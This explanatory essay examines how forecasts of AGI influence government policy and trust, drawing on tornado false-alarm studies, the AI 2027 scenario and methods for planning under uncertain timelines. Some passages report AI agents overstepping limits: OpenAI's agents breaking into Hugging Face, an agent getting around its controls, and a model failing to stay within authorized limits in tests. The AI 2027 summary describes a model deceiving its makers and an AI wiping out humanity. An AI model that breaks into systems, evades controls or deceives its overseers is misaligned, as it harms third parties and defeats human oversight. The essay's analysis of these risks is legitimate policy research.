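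In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* used a forecast of AGI to argue for a race. The commission advises Congress on relations with China. MeriTalk reports that the first of the report's 32 recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also called for multiyear government contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

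This is close to what the critics describe, because an expectation of AGI led to a request that public money go to the companies building it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

However, Congress created the commission in 2000 to examine the security risks of trade with China, and the commission would have looked for ways to compete with China regardless of the forecasts. The prospect of AGI led it to make a new and very ambitious proposal. Congress did not adopt that proposal outright, and a year later it set up only the Pentagon's committee to study AGI.

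The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less encouraging than the commission intended. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued. Similarly, a government that started an AGI programme because it believed China was racing might not stop if that belief turned out to be false.

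In June 2025, a witness told a House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two races. He thought the country could win the first, a familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, through deregulation and faster adoption of AI. He forecast that nobody could win the second, a race towards superintelligence, and that people could only hope to survive it. He therefore proposed talks with Beijing on superintelligence and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

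His testimony supports part of the critics' case, because a politician who wanted less regulation could quote only the first half. But the case for deregulation rested on ordinary rivalry, and the forecast of superintelligence was his reason for seeking an agreement with China. In the calculation above, he treated the accident as too harmful to risk.

Rivalry over AI also predates the recent forecasts of AGI, though they may have made it more urgent. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. More than a dozen governments had announced national AI plans by 2019, according to CNAS. When Axios (2025) interviewed two members of the US–China commission, it described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little appetite in the Trump administration or Congress for regulating AI.

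### Do the pauses of 2026 refute the critics?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes paused training, which would be surprising if their warnings were only marketing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after another agent got around its controls, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

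These decisions probably cost money, since an unreleased model earns nothing and competitors can use the time to catch up. That makes them better evidence of sincerity than an open letter. But nobody has published an estimate of the cost, and the pauses did not obviously deter investors. In the same week as the shelved release, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

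The pauses also followed incidents and failed tests. A company whose software has broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up some income to deal with a demonstrated danger, but they are weaker evidence of whether either company would do so because of a forecast. In February, Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

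Critics can also answer that voluntary restraint protects companies from binding rules, and experiments on environmental policy provide evidence for this. In 2019 Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz published experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies took modest voluntary steps to protect the environment, all three groups became less interested in strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

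An industry-wide pause, or an agreement like September's White House accord, could have the same effect on AI policy. Even a sincere pause could delay a law. On the other hand, OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, which suggests it isn't trying to avoid regulation altogether. But depending on its details, a national law could also replace stricter state laws. A fair test would be whether OpenAI supports a particular bill that restricts its most profitable products.

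### How much to believe an interested forecaster

A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast less informative, but it does not make the forecast false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. A company would predict this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because the prediction attracts investors either way. Hearing the company's prediction should raise the official's estimate only to about 23%. If the same prediction came instead from an independent forecaster, who would make it 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, it should raise her estimate from 20% to about 47%.

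A company's forecast of superintelligence is nearly worthless to an official as evidence, but it is not a reason to lower her own estimate. Critics who treat a forecast as false because Sam Altman made it are wrong to do so. The companies also have information that outsiders lack, since their staff use new models months before anyone else. The official could ask for test results and internal usage records, and have people with no stake in the companies interpret them.

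Researchers need a different kind of evidence to show that forecasts changed policy. The table lists what they should expect to find under each main explanation.

| If this mainly drives AI policy | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of AGI | Policy shifts after the forecasts move, even when rivalry and company profits have not changed |
| Rivalry with China | Policy follows Chinese advances, and other technologies with military uses get similar support |
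| Company profits | Policy follows lobbying, and other industries that lobby get similar treatment without any forecast |

American policy since 2025 seems to fit the second and third rows at least as well as the first. It didn't visibly slow down when Kokotajlo changed his forecast to later dates. The Trump administration has also loosened rules for coal and cryptocurrency companies, to which forecasts of superintelligence don't apply.

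Internal documents could give more direct evidence. The Commission's records showed whose remarks von der Leyen relied on for her claim about human-like AI, but few other governments have disclosed the sources of their own statements. Drafts of a plan from before and after an official heard a forecast would be even better, because they could show whether the forecast changed the plan's substance or only its introduction.

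Researchers could also run an experiment with legislative staff. Everyone would read the same date for AGI, but some would read that it came from an AI company and others that it came from an independent panel. Half of each group would also read that China was close behind. The staff would then divide a fixed budget between data centres and safety testing. If the date led staff to shift money to data centres only when the text mentioned China, rivalry would explain most of the shift.

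## What happens to trust when a forecast proves wrong?

False alarms seem to reduce trust less than forecasters tend to fear, at least when the danger is familiar and the precaution takes little effort or money. The fear comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz applied to honest warnings in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He argued that a false alarm makes the next warning less credible, even if there were good reasons for the alarm. If he was right, a forecaster who wrongly predicts AGI in 2027 makes other people's warnings about 2035 less credible.

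### Testing the fable on tornadoes

Much of the field evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records what happened next. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about. Suppose forecasters issue 100 warnings, tornadoes follow 25 of them, and another 10 tornadoes arrive without warning. The false-alarm ratio is 75%, and the probability of detection is 25 out of 35, or about 71%. Both percentages are close to the real American figures.

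The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found strong support for Breznitz in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a tornado in an area whose ratio was one standard deviation higher killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. But they did not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms could also have hills or heavy rain that hide tornadoes from both forecasters and residents.

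For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of counties affected by 17 storms between 2008 and 2010. They called within about a month of each storm and asked what people had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimated that if 70% of people in one county would take some protective action, about 66% would in a similar county with a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher. They urged caution about this result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

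For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues, because the margin of error in the later surveys excludes an effect as large as the one they estimated. The results may differ because the later surveys relied on older memories. The false-alarm ratio in the southeastern counties also averaged about 87%, and people who hear mostly false alarms may react little to a few more.

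### Why people misjudge how often warnings fail

The southeastern residents thought, on average, that 39% of their tornado warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure. Their guesses did not correlate with the actual false alarm ratio in their county. In the earlier telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%.

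Nobody tells the public when a warning has failed, and people disagree about what counts as a failure. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, 35% described a warning with no justification, and 7% mentioned siren tests and malfunctions. Some of the 35% thought forecasters had lied. People may also consider a warning correct if their trees blow down, even if no tornado formed, or false if a real tornado was ten miles away.

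Trust can also affect how people remember a forecaster's record. In the telephone survey, people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. That complicates Breznitz's claim, because remembering many failures could be a result of a low opinion of the forecaster as well as a cause of it.

It is still unclear how a county's true ratio could change residents' behaviour if they don't know it. They may be forming a habit without counting. Someone who goes down to the basement for five warnings and comes up each time to clear skies may stop going, even if she never calls any of them a false alarm.

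People don't necessarily resent false alarms. Lim and colleagues asked people how they feel during a tornado warning and when the tornado doesn't come. Relief rose by 1.6 points on a five-point scale, and anger did not change significantly. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having taken shelter or other action. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings are more likely both to notice false alarms and to act. In 2017, however, Jauernic and van den Broeke found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

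### Giving the odds along with the advice

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

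Most of the students received advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. The table shows the results over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The figures come from LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), except for the missed freezes, which are calculated from his other numbers.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Missed freezes | Money left if a student always followed the advice |
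|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $0 |

The most profitable advice called for salt on 45 nights, and 29 of these (64%) were false alarms. When a disaster costs much more than the precaution, a good warning system will usually give many false alarms, so anyone who judges it only by its false-alarm ratio will think it is broken.

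Students who received the most cautious advice about when to salt followed it less and made worse decisions than those advised to salt at a 20% chance of freezing. Some of this disobedience was sensible, since salting at a 12% chance loses money on average. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015) describes false alarms as perhaps a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

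Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. With the 20% threshold, the average expected cost of decisions was $1,050 a night for students who saw only the advice and $991 for those who also saw the probability. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so showing the probability eliminated almost half of the avoidable loss. It also made students more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 false alarms, had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance.

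Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments. In one, on the live BBC News website in October 2019, readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, which gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Across the experiments, numerical ranges made people less confident in the number but did not make them lose trust in its source, according to *Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

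These ranges were narrow, and the numbers described the present. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, gave a forecast for AGI that spanned several decades. Readers might conclude from such a wide range that the experts know very little, and the experiments do not show whether readers would still trust them.

### Missed alarms and false reassurance

False alarms waste people's time, apart from any loss of trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

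Forecasters can give fewer false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. The National Weather Service took this approach in the 2010s, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that it missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, so they did not expect the service to save lives by trading one for the other. In 2015, Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced people's trust in the service and their willingness to act on later warnings.

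The earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy shows how fear of a false alarm can contribute to a failure to warn of a real danger. By March 2009, small tremors had shaken the area for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who claimed to predict earthquakes from radon gas, had frightened people with his warnings. An earthquake he was said to have predicted for the nearby town of Sulmona did not happen. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought earthquake scientists to L'Aquila for a meeting, partly to calm the public. Its deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy.

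Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives said some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance, although local people traditionally went outside after a tremor. A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. Two years later, appeal judges acquitted the scientists. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but shortened his sentence.

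Nobody could have predicted which night the earthquake would strike. A run of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely, but one is still unlikely on any particular day. Officials could have told people this and let them decide what to do. For a family in an old stone house, a small probability might have justified a night in the car, though it would not have justified emptying the city for weeks. Officials had good reason to reject Giuliani's method, but his failed forecast was not evidence that the city was safe.

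### How a scenario became a deadline

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and surpasses human AI researchers later that year. Chinese spies steal one of its models. In the autumn, evidence leaks that OpenBrain's newest model is deceiving its makers, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers build a safer system and people survive, but a small group gains enormous power.

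Many people treated the year in the title of AI 2027 as its forecast. Marcus summarized it as a scenario in which "AGI is reached in 2027 and in short order kills us all". His summary leaves out both the ending in which people survive and the authors' doubts about the date. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. This revision prompted Marcus's attack on American AI policy and, by his account, annoyed the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, and he complained that popular technology podcasts had promoted it without letting him reply.

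Krishnan had some reason to be annoyed, since a busy official can't be expected to find out that a date in a title is earlier than the authors' median forecasts. But Kokotajlo's revision didn't justify Marcus's claim that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A forecaster whose median is 2030 can still think AGI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2029. Like De Bernardinis, Marcus treated the failure of an alarming prediction as grounds for reassurance. If officials believed him and AGI arrived in 2028, they would have been wrongly reassured.

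The more likely a forecaster said an event was, the more trust he should lose if it doesn't happen. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or to be an alarmist whose predictions come true only 5% of the time. If he gives an event a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate that he is sound from 50% to about 42%. If he gave it a 90% chance, she should lower it to about 10%. People who mistake a scenario for a confident prediction will therefore lose too much trust in whoever wrote it. This is one reason the philosopher Toby Ord advises against giving single dates.

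The most relevant experiment on revised forecasts suggests that changing a forecast damages trust less than getting it wrong. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) had 398 students decide whether to close schools, using snow forecasts made two days and one day ahead. The odds of a lower trust rating rose by about 15% for each inch of error in the final forecast and fell by about 7% for each inch of change between the two forecasts. The researchers suggest that a changed forecast alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more careful.

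An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that revisions reduced trust a little, so the improvement may not be reliable. The students also learned the actual snowfall after each pair of forecasts, whereas nobody could yet check either of Kokotajlo's dates when he changed his forecast.

The forecasters soon returned to earlier dates, beginning with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's update of April 2026. In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the programmer would arrive roughly 26 to 33 months after publication, between about June 2027 and January 2028.

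The project's updates concern different milestones, so they don't form a single series. But the forecasters changed direction within months, which suggests a difference of two or three years between their dates means little. The scenario may still prove badly wrong, since progress in programming is weak evidence of whether AI will deceive its makers or kill anyone.

The project doesn't seem to have lost its audience over the revision. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* covered a new essay in which the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending "what would actually be good" even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. The Hugging Face attack may have helped keep such warnings in the news that month, so the coverage does not show that readers had forgiven the earlier dates.

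### Forecasts that were too slow

Many AI forecasts have instead underestimated progress. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts taking part gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

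The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. This gives officials reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 date for AGI is too late, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a system can do very well on mathematics problems long before companies can rely on it for most office work.

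Some predictions about when AI would replace workers have been much too early. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still needed more radiologists a decade later, so following his advice would have left patients waiting longer. Forecasters may tend to underestimate how quickly AI passes tests and overestimate how quickly it replaces workers, though a few well-known examples can't establish that.

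People are more likely to notice when a forecast was too early than when it was too late. If the predicted year passes and nothing happens, anyone can see the failure. If a forecast of AGI in 2050 is too late, the error becomes clear only when AGI arrives, and by then the lost preparation time may matter more than the forecaster's reputation. If forecasters lose more respect for being early than for being late, they will be tempted to give later dates than they believe.

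### Warnings that people rarely hear

Respondents in the southeastern tornado surveys had a lot of experience with warnings, since their counties had received about 13 each, on average, over the previous five years. They knew that tornadoes were real, the warnings came from an official agency, and sheltering usually took less than an hour. Forecasts of superintelligence come from private groups that disagree with one another, concern something that has never happened, and may call for years of expensive preparation. People's tolerance of a 75% false-alarm ratio for tornadoes therefore doesn't show that a government would tolerate even one expensive false alarm about AI.

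A closer comparison is a rare warning that led to an expensive response, such as the year 2000 computer problem or the 1976 American swine flu programme. After an outbreak at an army base, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme when some of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The programme became a standard example of official overreaction, but it did not permanently stop governments from preparing for influenza. Congress paid for pandemic planning again after President George W. Bush requested it in 2005. We can't tell from one case how many smaller measures officials avoided in the meantime because they remembered 1976.

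Warnings given long in advance may lose people's trust. Black and Ashley (2011) describe an earlier analysis in which tornado warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10–15 minutes ahead. Much earlier warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning, possibly because people saw nothing happen and decided the alarm was false. AI forecasters ask people to stay alert for years, and Marcus declared the *AI 2027* forecast finished more than a year before 2027 began.

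Forecasters can help officials judge them by also making predictions that come due every few months, such as the longest programming task AI will be able to complete by December. The AI Futures Project has made a start by grading its own scenario, though outsiders should do the scoring. A forecaster could still be right every time about programming tasks and wrong about whether AI will escape human control, because predicting AI's progress on programming tasks requires no knowledge of whether people can control it.

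## How can a government plan when forecasts differ by decades?

A government that can't tell which forecast is right can still choose measures that would work reasonably well whether transformative AI arrives in two years or in forty. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends this approach in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

### Planning for a spread of dates

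Ord thinks there is too little evidence for anyone to pin down when AI will transform the world. Well-informed people disagree widely, and many are unsure of their own dates. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

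An official faced with this uncertainty may plan for whichever credible date she finds convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord expects that officials who wait for the forecasters to agree will be left with only crude emergency measures, because the uncertainty will last until AI is already changing the world.

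Ord wants governments to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He is less sure that AI safety specialists should do the same, since they may already concentrate too much on the next few years. A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an influence. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, which lowers the book's expected value by only about a fifth. A ministry could reason similarly about training specialists, who will probably finish in time to be useful.

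### Three measures and four presidential terms

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the figures still show how a spread of dates affects a plan.

Suppose a government is considering three measures, whose costs and benefits we have invented for this example. An emergency team could start within months, but its funding would last only until January 2029. An inspection agency would take until January 2029 to set up. Protecting power grids and hospitals against AI-assisted attacks would take until January 2033. Each measure reduces the loss only if it is in place when the AI arrives.

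| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided if in place | Chance that AI arrives while it is in place | Expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | $1 billion | $10 billion | 28% | $1.8 billion |
| Inspection agency | $6 billion | $30 billion | 72% | $15.6 billion |
| Protection for grids and hospitals | $12 billion | $60 billion | 37% | $10.2 billion |

By the cost-loss rule, the government should buy all three, for an average gain of $27.6 billion. If it planned only for the next term, when the AI is most likely to arrive, it would buy just the agency, because the team would disband before the AI arrived and the protection would come too late. Its average gain would fall to $15.6 billion, and it would have nothing in place if the AI arrived before 2029. Planning for Kokotajlo's median year, 2030, would lead to the same mistake.

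Suppose a second forecaster gives only a 2% chance of arrival in the current term. The emergency team is worth its cost if that chance is above 10%. An official who trusted the two forecasters equally would use their average, 15%, and fund the team. Ord thinks it is reasonable for planners to combine the forecasts of experts who disagree. An official who gave the slower forecaster three times as much weight would get 8.5% and not fund the team. Both officials would still think the agency and the protection were worth having at some point, though the second might start them later.

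The example assumes that measures against early arrival do no harm if AI arrives late. Ord thinks American restrictions on chip exports to China may be an exception. They could hold China back for a few years, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry and might be ahead.

### Comparing plans without probabilities

When planners can't agree on probabilities, analysts can use robust decision making to look for a policy that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Lempert (2019) warns in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the search for predictions can be "counter-productive and sometimes dangerous" when the world is changing fast.

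RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes four steps for choosing a policy. Analysts first agree with decision-makers on the goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties. They then use a computer to calculate how each policy would perform in many possible futures. Next, they search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails, which may suggest a better policy to test. Finally, they compare each policy's trade-offs, and the decision-makers either choose a policy or repeat the steps.

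For the invented measures, the table shows how much worse each plan does than the best plan for each arrival date. If the AI arrives before 2029, for instance, the best plan is the emergency team alone, which avoids $10 billion of loss for $1 billion. Buying all three measures avoids the same loss but costs $19 billion, so it does $18 billion worse.

| When the AI arrives | Do nothing | Agency only | All three measures |
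|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | $9 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | $24 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| After January 2033 | $72 billion | $48 billion | $1 billion |

Buying all three measures is never the best plan, but it falls short of the best plan by at most $18 billion, and every other combination could fall short by more. If the AI never arrived, the government would have wasted up to $19 billion, or less if the protected hospitals also withstood ordinary attacks.

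This result doesn't require an estimated date, but it does depend on officials' estimates of how much each measure would save. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, the whole plan would cost slightly more than it saved if each measure avoided only 40% of the loss that officials expected it to avoid. The government might therefore learn more from testing whether its measures work than from commissioning another forecast.

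A real analysis would vary many such assumptions at once. Water planners can do this with well-tested models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI causes harm, so a plan for AI could look robust only because analysts left out the futures in which it fails.

### Deciding in stages on the Thames

Planners can also leave some decisions until later. In a method called adaptive pathways, they map out several possible sequences of actions, take the steps needed soon, and set dates or conditions for choosing among the rest. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has planned this way for the tidal Thames since 2012. London and the estuary depend on 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers, including the Thames Barrier.

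The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* shows how planners work backwards from a future sea level. They expect that by 2070 the sea will have risen too far for the existing barrier to give the required protection against storm tides. Designing and building a replacement takes many years, so they have to choose by 2040 from seven options, which include improving the present barrier and building a new one further downstream. Four of the options have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so there is little to gain from choosing early.

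All the sequences start the same way because the agency has to maintain and improve the existing defences whatever it chooses later (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). It also plans to secure the land for every option until it picks one. That costs money in a crowded estuary, but otherwise somebody might build houses on the only suitable site for a barrier.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the planners check the condition of the defences, the number of homes at risk and other indicators every five years, and update the plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than they expect, they can bring the deadlines forward, but the planned wall heights stay the same. They therefore depend on forecasts much more for the timing of the work than for its design.

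A review also has to separate a real change from noise. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan assumed, although the 70-year average was slower. The agency thought a much faster rise unlikely and kept monitoring. However, it later moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream from 2065 to 2050, after projecting how often the barrier would have to close. The barrier should close no more than about 50 times a year on average, to leave time for maintenance.

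The government in the example could divide its $12 billion project in a similar way. Suppose it spends $1 billion now on surveys, designs and legal powers, and can wait until January 2029 to spend the other $11 billion without delaying the project's completion. There is a 28% chance that the AI arrives first and the government never spends the $11 billion, so the expected cost falls by about $3.1 billion.

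The Thames planners have decades of measurements, and the sea level they plan for rises by millimetres a year. But AI could become dangerous in less time than a government needs to build a defence. In that case, the government would have to finish the slow parts of its plan before any trigger was met, and leave only the quick parts for afterwards.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to concentrate on building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, because hospitals, courts and companies take a long time to adopt new tools safely.

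Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using Kokotajlo's percentages in the example. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or rules to work from, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them were wrong. They call some of these "no regret" measures, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and rules that require companies to report harmful incidents.

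They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. For example, researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, partly because the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Governments could fund better studies and joint projects between researchers who disagree about the risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor strongly oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. These include licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and a single flaw could affect them all. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

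The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. The paper considers an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Governments have been able to limit nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, the paper argues, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. It recommends spending money on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI.

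A few months can still be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they consider testing before release a fairly mild intervention. Their point about responsibility also weakened two months later, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule on how companies must contain their agents during tests restricts the people who caused that harm.

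Resilience is also politically difficult because it depends on legislators, several agencies, hospitals and local governments all doing their part. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at organizing this. American voters have also rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness.

### What if AI improves itself too fast?

Replying to the 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project argued that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years and soon exceed the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor assume, leaving society little time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take on more AI research gradually, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. The project's members agree that there will be no sudden jump, but say that growth can be continuous and still extremely fast.

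The two groups also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, which helps explain why hospitals are cautious. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors have adopted AI without waiting for their hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately. If the danger arises there, before a model is on sale, careful hospitals and well-defended power grids will not prevent it.

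METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate gives this argument some support. But a doubling is far short of the runaway growth that would make gradual adaptation useless, and better AI research does not by itself mean that people will lose control of the results.

The groups also disagree about how to treat a risk that might turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call such risks speculative. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until they measured its path more precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly clarify whether AI is likely to turn against its makers. The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to neglect the risk, and objects that many people dismissed COVID-19 as speculative in early 2020, when preparation would have been most useful.

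Narayanan and Kapoor ask for research on such risks, so it is too strong to say they neglect them. It is less clear whether that research would produce an answer in time. Astronomers had seven years before the asteroid YR4 could hit Earth, and they needed only a few more observations. If AI starts to improve itself within two years, researchers may still be arguing about the danger when it arrives.

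### Writing the policy into a story

The AI Futures Project tests policies by writing a detailed scenario and asking at each step what would happen next. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this method to several popular proposals, including retraining workers. If AI can do all office work and then learns to control robots, it may also take the jobs for which people are retraining. Retraining sounds sensible because workers found new jobs after earlier waves of automation.

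The method exposed a problem in their plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman programmer, but much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which also changed what they recommend governments do now.

A scenario's assumptions determine which policies fail in it. The project's members think legal liability rules would do little in *AI 2027*, because a company racing a Chinese rival would take the risk anyway. They accept that liability could work better if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. They also warn that a vivid story can make its writers overestimate how likely it is, and they recommend policies that would work in many other futures.

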